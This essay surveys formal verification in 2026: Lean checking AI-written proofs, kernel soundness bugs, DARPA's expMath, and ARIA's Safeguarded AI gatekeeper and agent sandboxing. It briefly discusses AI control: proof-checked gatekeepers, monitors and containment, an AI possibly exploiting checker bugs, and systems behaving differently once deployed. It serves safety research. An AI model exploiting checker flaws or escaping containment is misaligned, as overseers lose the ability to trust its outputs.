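Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, argues that security at scale depends far more on wider adoption than on stronger proofs. His abstract for the seL4 summit describes security as a matter of economics, in which defenders should make an attack so expensive that the attacker looks elsewhere. He blames the field's remaining difficulties largely on its own habits, such as promising too much and building tools that are painful to use. Kry10 sells an operating system based on seL4, so it would benefit from wider adoption.

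When few systems are verified, better proofs can make little difference to the total number of attacks stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers try once to break into each of 1,000 systems. If 20 of the systems have rigorous proofs that stop 95 percent of attacks, the proofs stop 19. Improving the proofs to stop 99 percent would stop less than one more. If 500 systems have a lighter protection that stops only 40 percent of attacks, it stops 200.

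The calculation assumes that attackers treat all systems alike. If they look elsewhere, as Dehnel-Wild intends, they may choose one of the 500 unprotected systems, which the Pentagon might also own. Some attackers also want a particular target, even if others are easier. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the Capstone, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a "skilled, well-resourced adversary can probably still break in" to software built with formal methods. When such an adversary is determined to enter a particular system, the strength of that system's proofs matters more than how many other systems have them.

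## Machine-checked mathematics and untrusted provers

The INSPECTA team can let an AI system repair broken proofs because a proof checker catches its mistakes. Mathematicians now use the same arrangement on a far larger scale. In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of several famous theorems, and one proof is 13 million lines long. Nobody will read all of such a proof, so people need other reasons to believe it.

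### Accepting a proof from a stranger

Suppose a stranger claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. Confirming this takes some searching, but if the stranger adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, a single multiplication confirms it. Whether the stranger is honest and how they found the factors do not matter. The two numbers are a certificate, a piece of evidence that is easy to check even if it was hard to find. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, explains proof assistants in these terms.

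In a proof assistant, the certificate is a complete proof in a formal language. Let C be the checker, S a statement and p a proposed proof. The checker is sound if, for every S and every p,

C accepts (S, p) ⇒ S follows from the axioms.

The axioms are the basic assumptions of the logic. The condition covers every proof p, including one written by an AI system or a fraud. A user therefore has to trust the checker C but not the author of p. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because the statement S may be true even if p is a bad proof of it.

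Lean, which dates from 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Its developers call the part that checks proofs the kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system kernel. The rest of Lean, including the automatic tools that search for proofs, does not have to be trustworthy. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says he thinks mathematicians most like being able to work with people they have never met. One person plans a project and others around the world fill in the missing proofs.

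### A short theorem in Lean

The following Lean code states and proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_plus_odd (m n : Nat) (hm : IsOdd m) (hn : IsOdd n) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some k, where `Nat` stands for the whole numbers from 0 up. The next two lines are the statement that, for any odd m and n, there is a number c such that m + n = 2c.

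The last three lines are the proof. They take numbers a and b for which m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1, and then propose c = a + b + 1. This works because

m + n = (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1).

The word `omega` calls an automatic tool that proves this equation. Lean turns the three lines into a much more detailed proof in which each step applies a rule of the logic, and the checker examines only that proof. If a bug in `omega` produced a wrong step, the checker would reject the proof.

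Once the checker accepts the proof, the statement holds for all m and n that satisfy the definition. The checker does not confirm that `IsOdd` means "odd". If the first line had `4 * k + 1` by mistake, 1, 5 and 9 would still count as odd, but 3 and 7 would not. The theorem's statement would look the same and still be true, and Lean would accept it after a small change to the proof. But the theorem would no longer cover 3 + 7, and only someone who read the definition would notice.

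### DARPA's expMath program

DARPA started Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) to make mathematicians faster. Its call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), attributes the slow progress of mathematics to two tasks. Mathematicians have to break a problem into lemmas, intermediate results that together prove the theorem, and then prove each lemma. The program page, *Exponentiating Mathematics*, describes the goal as an "AI co-author" that can do both.

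The program has two technical areas, and no organization may work in both. Teams in the first build AI that proposes lemmas and translates between ordinary mathematical writing and a language such as Lean. Teams in the second evaluate that AI every six months for 36 months.

An evaluator might take a published proof and remove a lemma. The usual proof that √2 is not a fraction, for example, relies on the lemma that a whole number whose square is even must be even. The AI would have to propose the missing lemma, formalize it, prove it and then explain the proof in ordinary language. DARPA's target is success on 90 percent of the problems, at 100 times the speed of a graduate student working by hand.

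DARPA selected 13 university-based teams on March 21, 2026, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026). UCLA's team, which includes the mathematician Terence Tao, received $5 million for three years to build an open-source system that works with both Lean and Isabelle. Another team, at New York University, is developing an automatic translator between mathematicians' papers and Lean. An expert needs from a day to several weeks to formalize one page by hand, according to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*. FirstIgnite's *UC Irvine & USC Secure $2.6M DARPA Grant for AI in Math* (2026) reports that UC Irvine and the University of Southern California received $2.6 million to measure how much AI helps mathematicians.

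DARPA designed expMath to speed up mathematics, not to withstand attackers. The program has no red team, and its evaluators measure the AI's correctness and speed, not whether someone could get the checker to accept a false proof. *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (DARPA, 2025) states that applications such as software verification will not count in the evaluation, so anything the program contributes to security will be a by-product.

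DARPA appears to have published no results from the program by early December 2026. One of the few public signs of the program from that autumn is in Caltech Mathathon's *40 hours, $1M+ AI credits, solve an open problem* (2026), which lists expMath among the supporters of an October weekend event where a hundred teams were to use AI to try to solve open problems.

Meanwhile, AI developed outside the program had overtaken much of its plan. DARPA had asked for evaluations in three fields and named a famous problem for each: the Navier–Stokes equations, the Riemann hypothesis, and P versus NP. By the end of November, AI had settled the first two. In 2025 DARPA had called translation into Lean "exceedingly difficult". *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. The program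 may still be useful for its evaluations and its interest in good lemmas. DARPA argues that mathematics advances through understanding rather than mere correctness, which is all a checker measures.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. It gives a very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 in computing costs per result.

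Human reviewers cannot keep up with proofs produced at that price. In October, the First Proof project had thirty experts meet for two days to grade five AI systems on ten research problems, and it announced that the best system solved nine (First Proof, 2026). The grading took about 1.2 expert-days per solution, for problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. At the same rate, OpenAI's release would take about 870 expert-days to check, and one of its papers has 199 pages.

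About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Leech and colleagues, who count only complete Lean proofs, put the share at 42 percent.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, confirms that none of the three had a Lean proof.

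The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean kept errors out of the other papers, because about 55 percent of the manuscripts had no Lean code. If errors were equally likely in both groups, three independent errors would all fall among the unchecked papers with probability 0.55³, or about 17 percent. But all three papers failed because of the same mistake, so the probability is closer to 55 percent. The case for the checked papers depends instead on how the checker works, since it would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

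OpenAI also repaired 14 other proofs within days. Leech and colleagues consider that normal for research at this level.

### When the statement is not the theorem

A Lean proof supports a paper only if the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed this match for OpenAI's release as of October 10. A month later, Xena reported that many papers still had not gone through this and other basic tests, though the post gives no reason to expect failures.

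The post shows how easily a statement can go wrong. A first attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might require that, for all a, b, c and n in `Nat` with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because `Nat` includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's Last Theorem is only about positive integers.

People would soon notice this mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove, like the one with `4 * k + 1`, is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake in a Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A subtle change to the arithmetic made 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 up. Six checkers correctly accepted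 the proof, because the altered statement is true. Trying the number 20 exposed the problem, since 3 + 3 is not 20. A few numerical tests can therefore reveal a fault in a statement that proof checkers will not find, however many are used.

Most known mismatches involve no deception. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that some of the formalizations were unfinished. Still, a reader who sees "Lean code included" can easily assume that the code verifies the main theorem.

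OpenAI's December 4 papers on the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions have a similar gap. They describe spaces with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the checked theorem covers one such space, while the papers also argue that there are infinitely many. One is enough to refute the conjecture, so the main result has a machine-checked proof even though the claim of infinitely many does not.

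How hard it is to audit a statement depends mostly on its definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains many definitions that experts have already read carefully. A theorem about objects missing from Mathlib needs new definitions, which somebody also has to check. The table compares three statements from the accounts by Xena and by Leech and colleagues.

| Theorem or conjecture | What a reader has to check |
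|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function have real part at most 7/8 | Nine lines that use Mathlib's definition |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

The proof about the zeta function takes 199 pages on paper, but a specialist can check the Lean statement in minutes. The company Axiom used an AI-written library to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the library's definitions carefully, and considers the successful proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since most random mistakes would make such a theorem false. But a successful proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, and no evidence against mistakes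 someone chose deliberately.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different objection by showing that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the written proof it accompanies. An AI system may change the argument while producing a proof that Lean accepts, so the Lean version does not confirm the written one. This is a defect for a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs only a faithful Lean statement of it and any valid proof.

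Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical language in general, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but an expert can still check a particular nine-line statement.

Several leading Lean users want to slow down for related reasons. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but warn that doing it badly is more likely to cause lasting damage than just waste resources.

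### Hidden assumptions

A proof may also depend on something that nobody has proved. Like Isabelle, Lean has a marker called "sorry" for a missing proof, and it lets users add axioms. Both are useful while work is in progress. But if a proof relies on an added axiom that is false or that merely restates the theorem, it doesn't establish the theorem.

This problem is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including any "sorry". Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so a reader can quickly spot any others in the list.

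That list does not include assumptions inside the statement. If the odd-number theorem also assumed m < 0, Lean would accept proofs both that the sum is even and that it is odd, because no number in `Nat` satisfies the condition. A reader would notice the impossible condition at once in a short statement, but might miss it in 5,600 lines of definitions.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs whose author may be dishonest. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file, along with the axioms they allow. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement and uses no other axioms. The person has to read only their own file and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

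Papers without formal proofs have no such list of assumptions. One of OpenAI's manuscripts shows that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Its 62 pages depend on two other new papers from the same release, which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. Readers have to trace these dependencies by hand, and a mistake in one result can carry over to others that rely on it, as happened in the three withdrawn papers.

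### Errors in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, attributes this to a programming mistake in Lean's checker, not to a fault in its logic. Three days after Kumar's publication, another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the flaw could have led Lean to accept any statement at all. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

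Nanoda accepted the disproof because of a separate, unrelated bug. Its developer had already fixed that bug, but the Collatz repository passed a week-old version of nanoda. Two independent checkers are unlikely to accept the same false proof by accident, but a prover searching for errors can construct one proof that exploits bugs in both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

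Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questions in *Why is it all in the kernel?* whether second checkers are worth the effort. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed. He also notes that Isabelle has had such errors, which matters for seL4 because its proofs depend on Isabelle.

Some evidence on the other side came within days, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's checker, and nanoda caught all of them. Because these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they do not show that nanoda has ever stopped a false proof that somebody relied on. Lean's developers still recommend independent checkers. They acknowledge in the release notes that some of the flaws could also have affected Comparator unless the user ran another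 checker alongside it.

The developers then applied formal verification to the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

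Users still have to trust the compiler and the supporting software that con-leche runs on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A fault in one language's compiler is unlikely to appear in the other's as well. The process is still partly circular because Lean's official checker checked the proof about con-leche, but a flaw in that checker would matter only if the proof happened to depend on it.

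Since October, Lean has included four additional checkers, and one command runs them all in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer. In November, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean, and mathematicians used con-leche to check it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean unless explicitly asked to. This is reassuring about today's agents, but it is weak evidence about how a future system with a stronger reason to cheat would behave.

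Size is a more immediate problem. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds. One AI-era project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura mentions proposals for libraries of over a billion. The present method of rechecking with independent checkers does not work at that size. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. A skeptic without such a machine would have had to trust someone else's report of the result.

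### Why checking software is harder

A serious cache flaw survived in seL4 because its proofs assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Pure mathematics has no equivalent of this failure, because the numbers in the Lean example are exactly what their definitions make them, whatever the hardware does. The checker does run on hardware, but anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check on another machine, while a drone has to work on the computer it carries.

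Mathematicians also start with better specifications. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and thousands of people know what it should say, so an expert notices at a glance if a formal version mishandles the case of 0. The requirements for a drone may exist only in one manufacturer's documents, and few people outside the project will ever compare them with what the drone should do. Unlike a theorem, they also change with each new version.

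Even a simple program requires decisions that mathematics does not. In a talk from March 2026, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. A natural specification for such a library is that, for all data x,

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

A program that returns its input unchanged also satisfies this equation, although it compresses nothing. The equation does not limit how much time or memory the program uses, and an attacker might exploit either to make a server unavailable. Someone has to decide which of these properties matter and add them to the specification.

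A more ambitious project began in April 2026, when the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers set out to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code. de Moura (2026) writes in *Lean* that more than 100 million people depend on it. A proof could show that the code follows the protocol and that the protocol keeps messages secret under stated assumptions about cryptography. Spyware on a user's phone could still read the messages after Signal had correctly decrypted them.

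## Britain's Safeguarded AI program

Britain's Safeguarded AI program set out to apply proofs to the actions of AI systems, such as one that helps run a power grid, whereas DARPA's programs applied them to vehicles, processors and mathematics. The program is funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund ambitious research. ARIA's home page for the program, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027, according to Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. By then Ammann had replaced the founding director, David Dalrymple, who became an adviser.

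Under the original plan, researchers would design mathematical languages for describing the world, along with software for checking proofs about it. A non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would then apply the result to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £14.2 million for the software and its user interfaces, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA had chosen nine teams for the applications by April 2025.

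### A gatekeeper for AI actions

ARIA (2025) called the intended product a "gatekeeper", an AI system that identifies and reduces the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ammann, had set out the general idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
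- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification within the model, and produces evidence that others can check.

In the strictest version, the gatekeeper admits an action only with a proof that every outcome the model allows is acceptable. Where chance plays a part, it requires a limit on the probability of harm. For an action a, a model M and a small number ε, the condition is

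P_M(harm | a) ≤ ε.

Ammann also mentions limits relative to doing nothing, which suit a power grid because it can fail whatever the AI does. Neither condition depends on the AI's motives or how it chose the action, so the operator does not have to trust the AI, just as a mathematician does not have to trust the author of a Lean proof.

The 2024 paper ranks versions of each component from weakest to strongest, starting with no explicit model, no specification and no quantitative guarantee. A developer could therefore adopt the approach in stages.

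### A battery on a power grid

A simplified example shows how the components fit together. The alternating current on the British grid has to stay close to 50 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Suppose an AI controls a battery that can supply or absorb up to 1,000 megawatts (MW). The AI sets the battery's output, u, once a second, and u is negative when the battery is charging.

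Let x be the frequency minus 50 Hz, and let d be the surplus of generation over demand without the battery. The engineers' world model, with invented numbers, is

next x = x + 0.0001(u + d), where −800 ≤ d ≤ 800.

The specification requires that x stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Nobody knows d in advance, so the checker has to consider every value the model permits. The worst case moves x by 0.08, which means that an action is safe if

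|x + 0.0001u| ≤ 0.42.

At 49.55 Hz, x is −0.45. Electricity is cheap, and the AI proposes to charge the battery at 200 MW. The left side comes to 0.47, so the checker rejects the proposal. A proposal to supply 400 MW gives 0.41 and passes. After a rejection, a simple backup controller takes over, an arrangement Ammann also describes.

The engineers must also prove that a safe action always exists. At the lower limit, where x = −0.5, the battery can supply 800 MW, which gives exactly 0.42. The upper limit works the same way, and the cases between are easier. A grid that starts within the limits will therefore stay there as long as the model holds.

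A real grid has too many generators and power lines for such a short proof, so Ammann's plan relies on neural certificates. An AI system learns a mathematical function whose existence implies that the grid stays safe, and a small trusted program checks that the function has the required properties.

### Where each component could be wrong

The model's factor of 0.0001 depends on the heavy spinning generators in power stations, which slow changes in frequency. If solar panels replace many of them, the factor might double. The approved output of 400 MW, combined with a shortage of 800 MW, would then lower x from −0.45 to −0.53, outside the limits. The model also has no variable for the battery's charge. A 1,600 MWh battery discharging at 800 MW is empty after two hours, and the safe action that the proof guaranteed no longer exists.

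The specification covers only the grid's frequency, so an action that overloads a power line can satisfy it. If the engineers later let the AI disconnect customers, it could cut off a hospital to raise the frequency without violating the specification.

The checker's program may contain a bug, as Lean's did in 2026, or a faulty sensor may give the checker the wrong frequency. The checker also offers no protection if the AI can reach the battery by another route. Preventing that is a containment problem.

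### Why testing is not enough

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that tests and red teams cannot support strong claims about advanced AI because they sample only some of the situations it will meet. A capable system might also behave differently once it is in use. In the battery example, suppose the operator wants less than a 1 percent chance per year of leaving the frequency limits. To be 95 percent confident of this from observation alone, the operator would need about 300 years without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Simulation is faster, but it also relies on a world model.

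The proposal has the same problem, since nobody can wait 300 years to confirm a figure calculated from a model either. Engineers can test parts of the model, such as how fast the frequency falls or how often power stations fail, but they may still combine the parts wrongly. For example, if two stations each fail on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. If the same storms cause both failures, that could happen once in 1,000 days. If the model wrongly assumed independence, a valid proof would then give a probability 1,000 times too low.

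A model-based guarantee is still better than a test result alone, because an engineer can find the model's assumption about storms and dispute it.

### No adequate model of the world

Critics of the approach doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough, let alone the social one. One reply is that a model can be vague as long as it is vague in the safe direction. ARIA's theorists are working on languages that combine ordinary probabilities with what they call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability at all. The gatekeeper would then require a limit that holds for every model in a set 𝓜:

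P_M(harm | a) ≤ ε for all M in 𝓜.

In the battery example, the engineers could allow the factor to lie anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.0002. At 49.55 Hz, the battery would then have to supply at least 550 MW to pass the check, instead of at least 300 MW. This range covers the grid with more solar power. But if the engineers also allow for a shortage of 1,200 MW, no output of a 1,000-MW battery can guarantee safety at 49.5 Hz, and they need a bigger battery or a weaker specification.

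The reply works for machines whose behavior follows known equations, but not for an AI that writes to the grid's human operators, because whether a message does harm depends on how people react to it. If the set of models included every possible reaction, the gatekeeper would refuse every message. Ammann partly concedes this. According to the plan, the goal for models in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics may have to shift from correctness to consistency, so a proof would show that a model does not contradict itself rather than that it is right.

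AI could help people write models, but a proof checker cannot detect a misleading one. Ammann lists this problem among the open questions and acknowledges that the benefit from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

### No agreed definition of harm

The people writing a specification also have to settle disputes over what it should require. During a power shortage, a hospital, a factory and a household would each define an acceptable outcome differently. For a grid, engineers can start with the frequency limits that regulators already set, but there are no comparable rules for a general-purpose AI.

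ARIA's answer is partly to fund social research on how affected groups could deliberate about acceptable risk, and on bargaining formulas that would combine their preferences. The program is also developing software that looks for edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification, so that people can see what they are approving. These tools could show that the battery's specification permits cutting off a hospital, but not whether the hospital should come before 10,000 homes. People would also have to agree on the formula for combining their preferences.

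### Proofs end where the model ends

Even a good model leaves things out, and an attacker or an inventive AI may find them. ARIA's plan therefore includes monitors that compare measurements with the model's predictions, an approach Carnegie Mellon's researchers used on the HACMS vehicles. A monitor on the grid would detect that the frequency was falling twice as fast as predicted. However, in the example the grid would leave its limits in only one second, and a monitor cannot detect a change in something that nobody measures.

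A developer might also decline to use a gatekeeper. The original plan was to try to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through one, but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

### Two changes of direction

In autumn 2025, close to the application deadline, ARIA canceled the £18 million project to develop specialized AI, which was to have run from 2026 to the end of 2027 (ARIA, 2025). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so ordinary models would probably soon have the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won. ARIA spent the £18 million on the mathematical tools instead.

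ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The nine existing teams were to finish their first round, and a few might get extensions. ARIA had intended the program to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. It said the program was based on the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and that events had disproved this.

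These are sensible reasons for spending the money differently, but the original idea remains largely untested. ARIA has no funded plan to put a leading AI in charge of a physical system behind a gatekeeper. Under Ammann's plan, the program could return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and could open another call in 2027, its last year.

The change also moved the program to a field where the first objection is weakest. Processor manuals define what each instruction does, so engineers can model software far better than they can model an economy.

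### The 2026 cybersecurity call

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million to test whether AI can make formal methods practical for cyber defense at scale. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sought three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, each to receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and one independent red team to receive £2 million to £3 million.

ARIA argues in its call that defenders have a natural advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks made only by sending data to a system. If engineers can specify how a program may behave and prove that it never does anything else, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". A footnote excludes deception of employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, and from this it derives a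 benefit of at least £1 trillion a year. That figure seems too high, because attackers who could no longer break the software would presumably turn to deceiving employees.

The call includes examples of suitable targets, which show how narrow the claims would be.

| Target | What the proof would establish | What it would take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Server for remote login (SSH) | Malformed input cannot corrupt memory, and a session opens only after valid authentication | Cryptography, operating system kernel |
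| Server for secure web connections (TLS) | The server follows the published standard and resists pressure to use weaker settings | Cryptography, operating system, hardware |
| Control software for private networks (WireGuard) | Devices learn only about the machines that the policy lets them reach | Encrypted connections, issuing of identities |
| Output channel of an AI system | Every output passes through all the required checks | The checks' judgment |

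Other examples concern proof checkers and the confinement of AI agents.

### Why ARIA cites HACMS

ARIA presents HACMS as a real-world demonstration that systems hardened with formal methods can withstand intense attack. Ammann writes in an open letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters), that expert red teams could not break HACMS's verified flight-control software. HACMS is a good precedent for isolating components but a poor one for communications, where Draper's red team still found critical vulnerabilities in the final vehicles. SSH, TLS and WireGuard are communications software, so much of the new work lies in the area that HACMS left unproved.

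ARIA also has a personal connection to the precedent, since its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led HACMS at DARPA.

The new program keeps the separation of builders from attackers but runs much faster. Each cycle lasts eight weeks, with six for building and verifying, one for the red team's attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team can follow the blue teams' work throughout, so it already knows something about the systems when the attack begins. But it has only one week to attack, compared with six for each HACMS assessment, and must divide its attention among several systems. AI tools will make up for some of these limits. If a team moves to a new target after each cycle, the old one may never be attacked again, and surviving a single attack would be fairly weak evidence that it is secure.

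Teams keep ownership of their software, but ARIA requires them to publish all specifications and proofs, so outsiders should be able to examine more than they could after HACMS.

### What AI has to change about the cost

ARIA estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year per 340 lines. Other estimates differ, probably because they include different parts of the work.

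ARIA expects a blue team to have two to four people. Four people working for six weeks provide about 0.46 person-years, enough to verify about 160 lines at seL4's pace. To verify a component of 10,000 lines in one cycle, they would have to work more than 60 times as fast. A team can spread a large target over several cycles, and seL4 was the first project of its kind, but the hypothesis still requires AI to do most of the proving. The budget therefore allows up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or up to £1.4 million over seven cycles, which is around half of a typical grant.

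As evidence that AI can do this, ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust with the Verus tool, and 27 percent in Lean. These results were already old when the call appeared. The benchmark also supplied the specifications, and Ammann acknowledges in the letter that getting those right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

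Stronger evidence came from outside the program in October 2026, when Anthropic published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. It worked with Theorem, which specializes in formal methods (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software converted the libraries' existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the tested code fail. The proofs total 180 million lines, more than any human team could have written. One compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction.

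The experiment largely confirms ARIA's hypothesis about the work of proving. It avoided the work of writing specifications, because the fuzzing tests already existed and mostly look for crashes and memory errors. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard, a richer specification that also already existed. ARIA's teams will often have to write their own specifications, particularly for new kinds of software such as systems that confine AI agents.

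### Published results and plans

Most of what the program has published so far is theory and preparation. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theorists' intended output as a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. At least seven of their projects had closed by September 2026, while others continued. Ammann's plan cites an April 2026 paper by two of the theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining Lyapunov functions, a common kind of stability certificate. Their method uses assumptions and guarantees, much as AGREE did for the HACMS aircraft. Such a method might let engineers certify each region of a grid separately.

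ARIA's home page describes the work of only one of the nine application teams in detail. That team, led by the start-up HASH, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA appears to have published no example of an AI running a real physical system under a checked certificate.

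The cybersecurity work has only begun. ARIA announced eight projects worth £22 million in an article dated October 29, 2026 in its *All Insights*. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA had planned for fewer projects in its call and expected the red team to handle three to five blue teams at a time. The call is still open for proposals.

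If the first teams started on September 1 as planned, their first cycle ended in late October. No red-team report appears to have been published by early December 2026. The projects are due to finish in November 2027.

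## What carries over to securing and containing AI

ARIA's list of software worth verifying includes the servers that run AI models and the compartments that confine AI agents. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running programs or sending email. Much of the evidence that verified software can resist attackers comes from drones and a helicopter. How far that evidence applies to AI depends on whether the defender wants to protect the outside world from the model, the model from thieves, or the model's behavior from manipulation.

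### From the camera partition to the sandbox

The HACMS red team could run any program inside the quadcopter's camera partition but could not break out of it. A sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that runs an AI agent's programs, is meant to confine them in the same way. One of ARIA's example targets is a runtime for AI agents. ARIA assumes that an attacker may have taken over the agent and requires only that the agent have no more authority than its designers gave it.

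An AI agent needs much more from its surroundings than the quadcopter's camera software did. The camera software sent its results over a narrow link to a component that checked them. An agent that writes software has to install packages, run tests and store files, and the barrier around it has to leave a connection open for each service. The quadcopter could also fly without its camera, whereas a company runs a sandboxed agent for the work it produces.

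### How models reached real systems in 2026

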